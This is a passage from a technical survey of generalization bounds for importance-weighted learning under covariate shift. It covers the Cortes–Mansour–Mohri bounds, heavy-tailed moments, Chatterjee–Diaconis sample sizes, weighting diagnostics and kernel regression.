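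Cortes and colleagues suggest using covering numbers, which count how many hypotheses are needed to approximate every member of the class to a given precision. PAC-Bayes bounds instead apply to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over hypotheses, and they replace log|H| with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from one fixed before seeing the data. If the fixed distribution is uniform over a finite class and the learner puts all its probability on one hypothesis, this divergence equals log|H|. Gabbianelli and colleagues prove a bound of this type for a slightly modified weighted estimate.

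### Data from several sources

Companies often run several versions of a system at once, each producing data from a different source distribution. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2019) extends the Bernstein-type bound to this case, for losses between 0 and L. Both error terms are multiplied by L. If every example counts equally, the square-root term contains the average of the sources' values of d_2, and the other term contains the largest weight from any source.

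More data can then make the guarantee worse. For example, if two sources have 5,000 examples each, with d_2 values of 2 and 8, the average d_2 is 5. The 10,000 examples then have an effective sample size of 2,000, compared with 2,500 for the first source alone. The theorem of He and colleagues also applies when the learner counts some sources more than others. Counting each source in inverse proportion to its d_2 raises the effective sample size to 3,125, the sum of the two sources' separate values.

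In the setting of He and colleagues, the target is the policy the learner is choosing, so d_2 differs between candidates. A policy with a low weighted empirical risk can still have a poor guarantee if it differs too much from the policies that produced the data. He and colleagues therefore minimize the weighted empirical risk subject to a limit on d_2.

### A lower bound for the weighted estimate

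A better proof might conceivably remove d_2 from these bounds. Cortes and colleagues show that this is impossible for a guarantee that covers every hypothesis in the class. Their lower bound has three conditions: M is finite, the variance of the weights is at least M²/n, and the class contains a hypothesis h_0 whose loss is 1 on every input. Then, with probability at least 2/41², some hypothesis in the class has a weighted empirical risk that differs from its true risk by at least

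√( (d_2 − 1)/(4n) ).

The hypothesis h_0 is enough to explain the result. Its true risk is 1, and its weighted empirical risk is the average weight in the sample, which has a standard deviation of √((d_2 − 1)/n). The theorem therefore concerns errors of at least half a standard deviation. It bounds their probability below by 2/41², or about 0.0012. This bound is very conservative, since by the central limit theorem errors of this size occur in about 62% of large samples.

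The condition on the variance rules out samples too small to show the problem. If the weights take one large value and one ordinary value, the condition roughly requires a sample to contain at least one heavy example on average. In the example with M = 100 and d_2 = 5, it requires 2,500 examples. With 10,000 examples, the lower bound is 0.01 and Maurer's upper bound is 0.055. The two bounds depend on n in the same way and on d_2 in nearly the same way, so the gap comes almost entirely from constants and the logarithm.

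This does not mean that a large d_2 must increase the error of every learning method. No reasonable method would select h_0, and other estimators estimate its risk accurately. For instance, dividing the weights by their sum gives h_0 an estimated risk of exactly 1 in every sample. Proving a limit on all possible methods requires a separate minimax argument.

Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, give a newer lower bound for the same weighted estimate, which shows why the M term cannot disappear in both directions. For any δ below 1/e and a large enough n, they construct two distributions and a function with values −1, 0 and 1. With probability at least δ, the weighted estimate of its mean is wrong by at least

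√( (d_2 − 1)/(eδn) ).

For d_2 = 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.38, while the square-root term of Bernstein's bound is only 0.083. This is consistent with Bernstein's bound because the construction uses a largest weight of about 3,800, which makes the M term large. The error occurs when one example with this weight appears in the sample and moves the average by M/n. Metelli and colleagues choose the weight separately for each n and δ, so the result does not show how the error changes for two fixed distributions as the sample grows.

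### Rejection sampling

A learner who knows M can discard data instead of weighting it. Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann introduced in 1951, keeps each source example x with probability w(x)/M. The kept examples are distributed in proportion to Q(x) · w(x)/M = P(x)/M, so they follow the target distribution exactly, and any learning method can use them without weights. On average, only one example in M is kept, which Cortes and colleagues call wasteful.

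In the example, the procedure keeps all of the rare group's roughly four members and about 96 of the 9,996 others. Hoeffding's one-sided error term is 0.122 for these 100 examples, compared with 1.22 for the weighted data. Discarding 99% of the sample improves the guarantee tenfold because Hoeffding's bound is so loose when weights are large. Bernstein's inequality gives a smaller error term than either, 0.075.

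The actual errors of the two estimates depend on where a hypothesis makes its mistakes. If it is wrong on 10% of cases both inside and outside the group, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.030 for the estimate from rejection sampling. If it is wrong on every member of the group and no one else, the two methods are about equally accurate, because both rely on the same four people.

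When the weights are modest, rejection sampling can do better than weighting. In the lending example, it keeps 2,000 of 10,000 customers and has an error term of 0.027, compared with 0.042 for Bernstein's bound. For a hypothesis that is wrong on exactly the high-risk half of applicants, the variance is 1.25/n with rejection and 2.25/n with weighting. Part of the weighted estimate's variance comes from random variation in the total weight, which does not affect an ordinary average of the kept examples.

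Rejection sampling needs a finite M. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, note that M log(1/δ) source draws are enough to obtain one exact target example with probability at least 1 − δ, which is about 300 draws for M = 100 and δ = 0.05. Without an upper limit on the weights, an exact example can be impossible to obtain. But if the chi-square divergence d_2 − 1 is finite, then up to logarithmic factors, (d_2 − 1)/ε draws are enough to select an approximate example, whose distribution gives every event a probability within ε of its target probability.

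## Bounds when the weights have no upper limit

Maurer's inequality covers unbounded weights for one fixed hypothesis, and the union bound extends it to a finite class. But most learners choose from an infinite class, such as all linear rules. The usual proofs for infinite classes assume a bounded loss, because otherwise some function in the class could take a huge value with tiny probability.

### When no sample is large enough

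Let x be uniform between 0 and 1. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, let f_k(x) be k when x is below 1/k and 0 otherwise, so every f_k has a mean of 1. With k = 1 million, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no x below 1/k, which makes the sample average 0. For any larger sample, a large enough k produces the same error. So although the law of large numbers holds for each f_k separately, no sample size limits the error for all of them at once.

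The traditional remedy is to assume an envelope, which is a single function with a finite mean that lies above every function in the class. In this example, the smallest function that lies above the whole class is 1/x rounded down. Its mean is infinite, so there is no envelope.

When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the weighted loss never exceeds the weight w, so w is an envelope with mean 1. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri write that importance weighting often has no suitable envelope, even for common distributions, which is too strong for such losses. However, a finite mean alone does not imply a general polynomial rate in n at which the error shrinks (*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α*, 2026).

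A finite second moment does imply a rate. The second moment of f_k is k² · (1/k) = k. Dividing the error by the square root of the second moment reduces the error at k = 1 million from 1 to 0.001, so functions with large k no longer have unusually large errors. Shalizi compares these scaled errors to z-scores. In importance weighting, the second moment of the weighted loss is at most d_2 for every hypothesis, so multiplying a bound on the scaled error by √d_2 gives a bound on the error itself.

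### Relative deviations

The proof starts with events instead of losses. If an event has a small probability q, the fraction of n examples in which it occurs has a standard deviation of about √(q/n). With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.0002 for an event with probability 0.0004, compared with 0.005 for an event with probability one half. A bound that allows the same error for both events is very loose for the rare one.

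The relative deviation of an event is (q − q̂)/√q, where q̂ is the fraction of the sample in which it occurs. Martin Anthony and John Shawe-Taylor, building on work by Vladimir Vapnik, gave a bound on it for a whole class of events. The probability that any event in the class has a relative deviation above ε is at most

4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/4),

where G is the growth function, applied here to events instead of hypotheses. The proof has three steps:

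- Imagine a second sample of size n. If an event is too rare in the first sample, the second still has more than a 1/4 chance of containing at least the expected number of occurrences. The probability of a large deviation is therefore at most four times the probability that the two samples differ by a similar amount.
- Pair the examples of the two samples and swap each pair or not by the toss of a coin, which leaves all probabilities the same. A pair affects the difference between the samples only if the event occurs in exactly one of its members. The number of such pairs is at most the total number of occurrences, so by Hoeffding's inequality the difference is of the order of the square root of that total.
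- Apply the union bound to the G(2n) or fewer ways of dividing the 2n points.

### From events to the expected loss

Let Z be the weighted loss w(x)L_h(x) of a hypothesis. Since Z is never negative, its mean is the integral of its tail probabilities:

R(h) = ∫ Pr(Z > t) dt, for t from 0 to ∞.

The weighted empirical risk is the same integral with sample fractions in place of probabilities. The second moment of Z, written V² here, is the integral of 2t · Pr(Z > t).

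If the relative deviation is at most ε, the error at t is at most ε√Pr(Z > t), which shrinks as t grows. A constant error bound would be useless, because its integral over the infinite range of t would be infinite. The proof then splits the range at V/2 and V/(2ε).

- Below V/2, the square root is at most 1, so this part contributes at most εV/2.
- In the middle range, write √Pr(Z > t) as √(2t · Pr(Z > t)) times 1/√(2t). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of the product is at most V · √(½ log(1/ε)), so the contribution is at most εV√(½ log(1/ε)).
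- Above V/(2ε), the sample may contain no examples at all. The shortfall is then the whole remaining integral of Pr(Z > t). This is at most εV, because multiplying the integrand by 2t, which is at least V/ε here, gives an integral of at most V².

The risk therefore exceeds the weighted empirical risk by at most

εV ( 3/2 + √(½ log(1/ε)) ).

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri treat the last two ranges together, which improves the bracket to ½ + √(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

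The logarithm comes from the middle range, where the integral of 1/t grows without limit as the range widens. If the weights have a finite moment of order above 2, the same paper shows that the integral of √Pr(Z > t) converges, so the logarithm disappears. But the higher moment can be much larger than V. For two Gaussians whose means differ by one standard deviation, the third-moment version is tighter only beyond about half a million examples (for a class with pseudo-dimension 10 and δ = 0.05).

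### Pseudo-dimension

The events in this argument have the form "the weighted loss of h exceeds t", for every hypothesis h and every threshold t. The pseudo-dimension measures how rich this collection of events is. A class of real-valued functions shatters a set of points if each point can be given a threshold so that, for every subset of the points, some function in the class reaches the threshold at each point in the subset and falls below it at each of the other points. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

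For the 0-1 loss it equals the VC dimension, the corresponding measure for classes of yes-or-no rules. The rules "positive if x exceeds c" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can label the smaller of two points positive and the larger one negative.

If the pseudo-dimension is p, Sauer's lemma bounds the growth function G(2n) by (2en/p)^p. For p = 10 and n = 10,000, the natural logarithm of G(2n) is at most about 86, whereas that of the number of possible labelings of 20,000 points is about 13,900.

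Multiplying every loss by the same positive weight does not change the pseudo-dimension. Cortes and colleagues prove this in 2010 by observing that

w(x_i) L_h(x_i) ≥ r_i exactly when L_h(x_i) ≥ r_i / w(x_i).

If the weighted losses shatter some points with thresholds r_i, the unweighted losses shatter the same points with thresholds r_i/w(x_i), and vice versa. Even very uneven weights therefore do not increase the pseudo-dimension, and they affect the bound only through d_2. The argument requires the weight at a point to be the same for every hypothesis. It does not apply when the learner is choosing the target policy, because each candidate policy then has its own weights.

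### The bound and its rate

The main theorem of the 2010 paper puts these pieces together. Suppose that the unweighted losses have pseudo-dimension p, that d_2 is finite and that no weight is zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ weighted empirical risk + 2^(5/4) √d_2 · ( (p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n )^(3/8).

M does not appear in the bound. For p = 10 and δ = 0.05, its error term is about 0.41√d_2 with 10,000 examples and 0.085√d_2 with a million. For the two nearly identical Gaussians, √d_2 is almost exactly 1, so the bound is informative even though Hoeffding's error term is infinite. With d_2 = 5, the error term is 0.91 for 10,000 examples, which is almost useless, and 0.19 for a million.

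The power 3/8 gives slower convergence than the usual 1/2. Ignoring logarithms, halving the error takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of 4. The sample also has to grow in proportion to d_2^(4/3) to keep the same precision, so n/d_2 understates how much uneven weights reduce precision under this bound.

But the slow rate comes from a simplification in the proof. In the 2010 version, the tail argument gives a scaled error of at most ε√(2 − log ε), where ε is of the order of 1/√n. To get a formula in n, one has to solve for ε, and the logarithm makes this awkward. Shalizi notes that the Lambert W function would give an exact solution. Cortes and colleagues instead use the inequality

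ε√(1 − ½ log ε) ≤ ε^(3/4),

which holds for ε between 0 and 1. Substituting u = ½ log(1/ε) reduces it to the familiar 1 + u ≤ e^u. A scaled error of the order of ε^(3/4), with ε of the order of n^(−1/2), gives n^(−3/8).

No exponent above 3/4 works on the whole interval, but the obstacle is near ε = 1, where the bound is uninformative. For small ε, keeping the logarithm loosens the bound far less than lowering the exponent by a quarter. The 2010 paper mentions a more precise version that converges faster but is harder to read. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri keep the logarithm in their 2013 paper and obtain n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. With the same p and δ, their bracket gives 0.35√d_2 for 10,000 examples and 0.051√d_2 for a million. The improvement is small for small samples and grows with sample size.

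### Gaps in the earlier proofs

Vapnik's 1998 book had already given one-sided bounds for unbounded losses under the same kind of moment assumption. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri present much of their paper as a survey, which they wrote because they found the existing proofs incorrect or incomplete. They object that one step in Vapnik's proof replaces an integral with another that covers only part of the range and is therefore smaller. A later book uses a different argument, and they could not justify several of its steps.

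The proof of the relative deviation bound also had a gap. Its first step uses the fact that a binomial count is at least its mean with probability greater than 1/4 whenever the mean is above 1. Several publications relied on this, but Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri knew of no proof in the machine learning literature before Greenberg and Mohri's in 2013. An attempt from 2005 did not cover the general case. The constant cannot be larger than 1/4. In two trials that each succeed with probability just over 1/2, the mean is just over 1, so the count reaches it only if both trials succeed, and the probability of that is just over 1/4. Earlier authors had also ignored the division by zero for events of probability 0, which the 2013 paper avoids by adding a small constant to the denominator.

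The new one-sided bounds agree with Vapnik's up to a constant factor, so the correction changed the proofs far more than the results. The paper also proves a bound for the opposite direction, where the weighted empirical risk is too high, using the second moment computed from the sample instead of the true one. An example with a very large weight that inflates the risk estimate also inflates the sample's second moment, so the bound becomes loose in the samples where the estimate is far too high. This bound is therefore compatible with the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues.

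### When the second moment is infinite

The method still works if only a moment of some order α between 1 and 2 is finite. The proof divides the deviation of each event by q^(1/α) instead of √q and replaces Cauchy–Schwarz with Hölder's inequality. In the resulting bound of Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, the error shrinks as n^(−(α−1)/α), up to logarithms, and is proportional to the αth root of the loss's αth moment.

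For a loss between 0 and 1, the αth moment of the weighted loss is at most E_Q[w^α]. Cancelling one factor of Q turns this into E_P[w^(α−1)], which is d_α^(α−1). Apart from logarithms and the size of the class, the error term is therefore of the order of

(d_α / n)^((α−1)/α).

At α = 2 this is √(d_2/n). For smaller α, n/d_α replaces n/d_2 as the effective sample size, and the error falls more slowly as the sample grows. Halving the error takes 4 times as many examples at α = 2, 8 times as many at α = 1.5 and 64 times as many at α = 1.2.

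For Gaussians with equal means and a source narrower than the target, d_α is finite only when the exponent (α − 1)/α is below (σ_Q/σ_P)². If σ_Q/σ_P is 0.3, the exponent is therefore less than 0.09, and halving the error term takes more than 2,000 times as much data. This is consistent with the failed learning runs at that ratio in the 2010 experiment, though a slowly shrinking upper bound does not prove that the error itself shrinks slowly.

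*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* obtains the same exponent with a different argument. It bounds the average gap between risk and empirical risk for a given learning method, using a measure of how strongly the chosen hypothesis depends on the sample in place of the size of the hypothesis class.

### Allowing for small differences between hypotheses

Counting labelings treats two hypotheses as different whenever their losses fall on opposite sides of a threshold, even if those losses are nearly equal. The count can therefore be very large even if nearly all hypotheses in the class are close to one another. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2020) replaces the count with a covering number for the losses on the sample, with a precision of ρ/2. This adds an extra ρ to the error term. A larger ρ lowers the covering number, so the best choice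 of ρ balances the covering number against the added error.

The improvement is less clear for importance weighting. Positive weights leave the pseudo-dimension unchanged but change covering numbers, because a difference of 0.01 between two losses becomes a difference of 1 at an example with weight 100. A cover may then have to approximate the class much more finely at the examples with the largest weights.

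The 2020 paper also improves the relative deviation bound for α below 2. The 2013 version contains the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelings, whatever the value of α. The new version instead raises that logarithm to the power 1 − 1/α, which is 1/3 at α = 1.5. But its constants are larger. With the constants as printed, the new version is tighter at α = 1.5 only if the logarithm exceeds roughly 16,000, so it helps only for very rich classes.

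### Sharper bounds from 2025 and 2026

A more direct proof avoids the tail integral. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, bound the risk for non-negative losses with a finite moment of order between 1 and 2. Applied to weighted losses with a finite d_2, their result implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

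R(h) ≤ weighted empirical risk + 2ℜ + √( 2d_2 log(1/δ)/n ).

The last term is exactly Maurer's error term for a single hypothesis. The bound depends on the size of the class through ℜ, the Rademacher complexity. If each weighted loss in the sample is given a random sign, ℜ is the expected value, over signs and samples, of the highest average signed loss that any hypothesis in the class attains. A rich class can match random signs well, so its ℜ is large.

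The proof looks at the largest amount by which any hypothesis's risk exceeds its weighted empirical risk. McDiarmid's inequality, the classical tool, requires a fixed limit on how much one example can change this quantity, and with weights that limit is M/n. But a heavy example can only push the quantity down by a large amount. Swapping any example for a harmless one raises it by at most that example's own weighted loss divided by n, and the second moment of this loss is at most d_2. Eshima and colleagues show that controlling such upward changes is enough. In place of the inequality behind Maurer's proof, they use

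e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^α/α, for u ≥ 0 and α between 1 and 2,

so the result extends to an infinite second moment, with a confidence term that shrinks as n^(−(α−1)/α). Gholamali Aminian had proved a similar bound for finite classes earlier in 2026.

For the 0-1 loss, Massart's lemma gives ℜ ≤ √(2d_2 · p log(en/p)/n), where p is the VC dimension. With p = 10 and δ = 0.05, the three bounds have the following error terms, each to be multiplied by √d_2.

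| Examples | 2010 theorem | 2013 bound | Eshima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.012 |

At 10 million examples, the newest bound is about a third of the 2010 bound. It still depends on √d_2, so the improvement does not reduce the penalty for uneven weights.

Comparing the learner's choice with the best hypothesis in the class also requires a bound in the other direction, but only for the best hypothesis. Bernstein's inequality can't provide this bound without a finite M. Chebyshev's inequality gives √(2d_2/(δn)) if half of δ is used for this bound. For d_2 = 5 and n = 10,000, this term is 0.14 at δ = 0.05 but 1 at δ = 0.001.

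The median-of-means estimator can restore the logarithmic dependence on δ in both directions. It splits the sample into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages, so a single heavily weighted example can distort only one batch's average. Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, prove that the estimator achieves this for a whole class of functions at once, given a finite moment of order α between 1 and 2 and a condition on how well finitely many functions can approximate the class. The error again shrinks as n^(−(α−1)/α), so the median improves the dependence on δ but not the rate in n.

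The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use. For a variance of 5 and an error of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 7,002 batches of 51.2 million examples each, or about 360 billion examples in total. The method can run without this many batches or examples, and in ordinary use the number of batches is on the order of log(1/δ).

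## When the second moment misleads and when weighting is needed

Every bound so far contains d_2 or a similar moment and applies to a learner that weights its examples. Both choices are open to doubt, because an average can be accurate in nearly every sample even when its variance is enormous, and a learner sometimes does better without weights.

### A sample size based on the typical weight

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is

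D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) = E_P[log w],

the average logarithm of the weight over target examples. Its exponential, exp(D), is therefore the geometric mean of the weights over the target, while d_2 is their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is never the larger of the two. In the lending example it is 1.67, and d_2 is 2.78.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the geometric mean of the weights over target examples, exp(D), often gives the right sample size. Here D is the mean of log w over target examples, and s is the typical distance of log w from D. A sample of exp(D) times a few factors of e^s is enough for an accurate weighted average, and a sample of exp(D) divided by a few such factors is not. If s is small compared with D, the logarithm of the required sample size is about D.

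For a loss between 0 and 1 and n = exp(D + t), their argument bounds the expected absolute error by

e^(−t/4) + 2 Pr_P(log w > D + t/2).

(The published theorem has the square root of the probability because it also covers unbounded functions.) The proof sets a threshold a = exp(D + t/2) and treats the examples above and below it separately.

- Below the ceiling, the second moment of the weighted loss is at most E_P[w] restricted to w ≤ a, which is at most a. The standard deviation of the average is then at most √(a/n) = e^(−t/4).
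- Above the ceiling, the examples contribute at most Pr_P(w > a) to the risk, and at most the same amount on average to the weighted empirical risk.

For the converse, take n = exp(D − t) and lower the ceiling to a = exp(D − t/2). The weights average 1 under the source, so by Markov's inequality a source example has weight above a with probability at most 1/a. A sample of n examples therefore contains one with probability at most n/a = e^(−t/2). But if log w is concentrated, nearly all of the target's probability is on examples with weight above a. Most samples contain none of these examples, and their weights average close to 0 instead of 1.

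### Shifted Gaussians and biased coins

For two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means differ by μ, the logarithm of the weight is Gaussian under the target, with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. So exp(D) is exp(μ²/2), the square root of d_2 = exp(μ²). The last two columns below give the sample size that guarantees an expected error of at most 0.35. The first uses the bound above, and the second uses the variance.

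| μ | exp(D) | d_2 | n from the bound with D | n from the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 150 | 14 |
| 3 | 90 | 8,100 | 190,000 | 66,000 |
| 5 | 270,000 | 7 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^43 | 9 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^44 |

For moderate shifts, the variance still gives the better guarantee, because s = μ is not small compared with μ²/2. The new bound is clearly better only for large shifts, where both sample sizes are too large to be practical.

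Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with coin tosses. Each example is the number of heads in N tosses, and the probability of heads is p in the source and r in the target. Then

D = N [ r log(r/p) + (1−r) log((1−r)/(1−p)) ] and d_2 = [ r²/p + (1−r)²/(1−p) ]^N.

Both sample sizes grow exponentially with N, but d_2 grows faster. For 100 tosses with p = 0.5 and r = 0.7, exp(D) is about 3,700 and d_2 is about 2.8 million. Here s is 3.9, so multiplying exp(D) by e^s once gives about 180,000.

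With a million source examples from this pair, the average weight is usually close to its expected value of 1, even though its standard deviation of 1.7 suggests that the estimate is worthless. In about three out of four samples of this size, no example has more than 74 heads. Only 16% of the target lies beyond that point, so the weights in these samples average about 0.84. The variance comes mostly from examples with around 84 heads, which have weights of about 500 million. Roughly one sample in 800,000 contains an example with at least 84 heads, and the average weight in such a sample is in the hundreds.

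### How both results can hold

The two sample sizes come from bounds on different errors. The variance bound controls the mean squared error, to which rare large errors contribute heavily. The theorem with D controls the absolute error, which is small if most samples give accurate estimates and large errors are rare enough. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but too strict a requirement, because the mean squared error can be infinite even when the method almost always gives small errors.

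The number of examples needed also depends on which functions are averaged. Sanz-Alonso treats the weights in a sample, divided by n, as a distribution over its n examples. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution is at most log n and its chi-square divergence is at most n − 1, with both maxima reached when one example carries all the weight. If n is well below exp(D), the sample therefore cannot reproduce D, and with probability at least one half the estimate is noticeably wrong for either the total weight or the average of log w. The same argument with the chi-square divergence shows that about d_2 examples are necessary, but it concerns the average of w itself instead of log w. A learner whose loss lies between 0 and 1 does not need to average a function that large.

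Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove that estimation with self-normalized weights needs about d_2 examples for bounded functions. They assume that the standard deviation of the weights over target examples is smaller than their mean, d_2. If the weights cluster tightly around d_2, then log w clusters around log d_2, and the two sample sizes agree. Shifted Gaussians violate the assumption when μ exceeds about 0.83.

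In some applications, the choice of measure does not affect how fast the required sample size grows. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, study simulations of rare events in systems with weak random noise, using proposal distributions centred on the most likely way for the event to happen. As the noise shrinks, the sample sizes given by the variance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence grow at the same rate, with different constants.

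The geometric mean can also be far too optimistic. In the earlier example, one group makes up 4% of the target and has weight 100, while everyone else has weight 0.96. exp(D) is only 1.16, although a learner needs thousands of examples to see the group at all. The theorem is still correct, because log w is far from concentrated and the probability term stays at 2 × 0.04 until n reaches about 8,600. An absolute error of 0.08 may be acceptable for the overall risk, but an estimate with that much error can fail to detect a hypothesis that is wrong on the entire group. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for rare events, where the relative error matters.

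D is most useful when d_2 is infinite. For two Gaussians with equal means and a source with 0.3 times the target's standard deviation, D is 3.9 in one dimension. In two dimensions, D is 7.7 and exp(D) is about 2,200, but s is about 10, so the sufficient sample size is many orders of magnitude larger than exp(D). This is consistent with the failed runs in the 2010 experiment.

This also explains how the theorem fits with the bounds for infinite variance, whose error term is of order (d_α/n)^((α−1)/α) for α between 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, d_α approaches exp(D) and the exponent approaches 0. So a weighted average begins to work when n is roughly exp(D), but exp(D) doesn't determine how fast the error falls as n grows further.

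### When a sample hides its own error

In practice the learner rarely knows D or d_2. A common substitute is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the squared weighted losses in the sample, and to stop collecting data when the estimate is small. But if the sample has missed the large weights, the estimate omits them too, so it can be small even when the true variance is large.

The coin example shows how misleading this can be. In about 40% of samples of 1,000, no example has more than 65 heads. The weights in those samples average roughly 0.16, and the estimated standard deviation of that average is roughly 0.06. The true value is 1, about 14 estimated standard deviations away. Chatterjee and Diaconis plot the estimate for samples of up to a million, and it stays fairly small throughout.

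They also prove that the problem is general. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size depends only on ε, so it is the same for every source, target and function of bounded size, however far apart the distributions are. The result is weak in practice, because for ε = 0.1 the theorem guarantees only that this sample size is below about 10^303. But it shows that a small estimated variance is not proof that the average has converged.

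Sanz-Alonso's table of sample sizes seems to contain the same error. For Gaussians whose means differ by 3.5, it lists a necessary size of about 10^4, based on a chi-square divergence estimated from 10^8 random draws. The exact divergence gives about 173,000. The second moment depends mostly on points near x = 7, and 10^8 draws from the source would rarely include one above 5.7. The draws probably came from the source, which would explain the low estimate.

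The effective sample size computed from such a sample is also too high, but it can still give a useful warning. In the coin sample with no more than 65 heads, it is about 7 out of 1,000, which is low enough to cause concern. It can also give no warning, as in an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis. The source is uniform on the numbers from 1 to N, and the target puts about half of its probability on N and spreads the rest evenly. With N = 1 million, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing N, and therefore about half of the target's probability. All the sample's weights then equal 0.5, so the computed effective sample size is 10,000, the highest possible value, and the estimated variance of the total weight is zero.

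The average weight reveals this failure, because it is 0.5 instead of 1. This check requires exact weights and doesn't work once they are divided by their sum. It is also poor at detecting when a small group is missing from the sample. If the missing group makes up 4% of the target, the average weight is 0.96, which looks like ordinary sampling variation.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a diagnostic based on the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. They prove that this average must be small if the weighted average is accurate, and give a heuristic argument for the converse when log w is concentrated. In the coin sample above, the share is about a third, which is a clear warning. The diagnostic fails in the example with the numbers from 1 to N, which they give as a counterexample. Drawing repeated samples in a simulation takes only computing time, but a learner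 with one training set has only one value of the share.

When d_2 is infinite, Sanz-Alonso recommends an effective sample size based on D, computed as the exponential of the entropy of the self-normalized weights. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) traces the use of this entropy for monitoring back to work from 2008. If one example carries half of the weight and 9,999 others share the rest equally, the usual formula gives 4 and the entropy-based formula gives 200. The entropy-based formula is less sensitive to a single heavy example, but like the usual formula, it uses only the weights in the sample.

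### A correct model needs no weights

Reweighting makes the training objective match the target, but the best hypothesis may be the same for the training and target distributions. Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift made this point for maximum likelihood, where the learner picks the parameter θ that gives the observed labels the highest probability. A model is correctly specified, or well specified, if some value θ* gives the true distribution of the label for every input.

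*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows that, at any fixed input x, the expected log-likelihood under θ* exceeds that under any other θ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two label distributions. This divergence is never negative, so θ* is best at every x and therefore best on average over any distribution of inputs, including the source and the target. An unweighted learner with enough source data finds θ*, provided those data can identify it.

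Weighting by any positive function also leaves θ* the best choice, but it adds variance. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, report Shimodaira's result that, when the model is correct, the unweighted estimator has the lowest large-sample variance of all weighted likelihood estimators. They extend this result to finite samples and to all methods by showing that, under regularity conditions and for large enough n, the unweighted estimator is minimax-optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors, meaning that no method has a substantially lower worst-case error over the problems considered. Their theorem does not require bounded weights.

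The size of the saving is clear in linear regression with one input, no intercept and noise of variance 1. The source input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has its mean shifted by μ. The expected squared distance between the fitted and true lines, averaged over the target, is about (μ² + 1)/n for the unweighted estimator. Shimodaira's formula for the weighted estimator gives

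exp(μ²) · (4μ² + 1) / ((μ² + 1) n).

For μ = 3 the two numerators are 10 and about 30,000, so in large samples weighting needs about 3,000 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. The unweighted learner needs less data because it relies on the relation near x = 0 being a straight line that continues to x = 3.

That assumption can cause error when the true relation is not a straight line. Suppose instead that the label is exactly x², the target mean is 1, and the learner can now choose a line with any slope and intercept. The best line is flat at height 1 under the source and 2x under the target. As the sample grows, an unweighted learner converges to the flat line, with a mean squared error of 7 on the target, while a weighted learner converges to 2x, with an error of 2. More source data will not close this gap, but adding quadratic functions to the class will.

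### Minimax rates in kernel regression

Lines and other models with a fixed list of parameters can easily fail to include the true function. Kernel methods use much richer classes. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function that minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty λ times the function's squared norm, where the norm measures how rough the function is. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) analyses this method assuming that the true function has a finite norm, so that it lies in the class.

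Suppose first that no weight exceeds B. For any function g,

E_P[g²] = E_Q[w g²] ≤ B · E_Q[g²].

If g is the difference between the fitted and true functions, the squared error on the target is at most B times that on the source. If the class has finite rank k, meaning that k coefficients describe each function, an unweighted fit has source error on the order of k/n, so its target error is at most on the order of Bk/n. Ma and colleagues prove this bound up to a logarithmic factor, and show that for some source and target with weights of at most B, no method can do better than a constant times Bk/n. Unweighted kernel ridge regression is therefore minimax-optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It doesn't need the individual weights, and for richer classes it needs only B, to set λ.

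For richer classes the penalty λ has to shrink as B grows. In a typical case where the best possible error is of the order of (B/n)^(2/3), λ must fall as B^(−1/3). A smaller penalty lets the fitted function be rougher than the true one, which is necessary because a stricter method can fail. Suppose the learner knows that the true norm is at most 1 and minimizes the squared error over functions within that limit. Without covariate shift this is also optimal, but Ma and colleagues construct cases with shift in which its error is at least of the order of B³/n². If B grows as n^(2/3), this error does not shrink, while that of kernel ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). The limit forces the learner to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, and it favours inputs that are common in the source.

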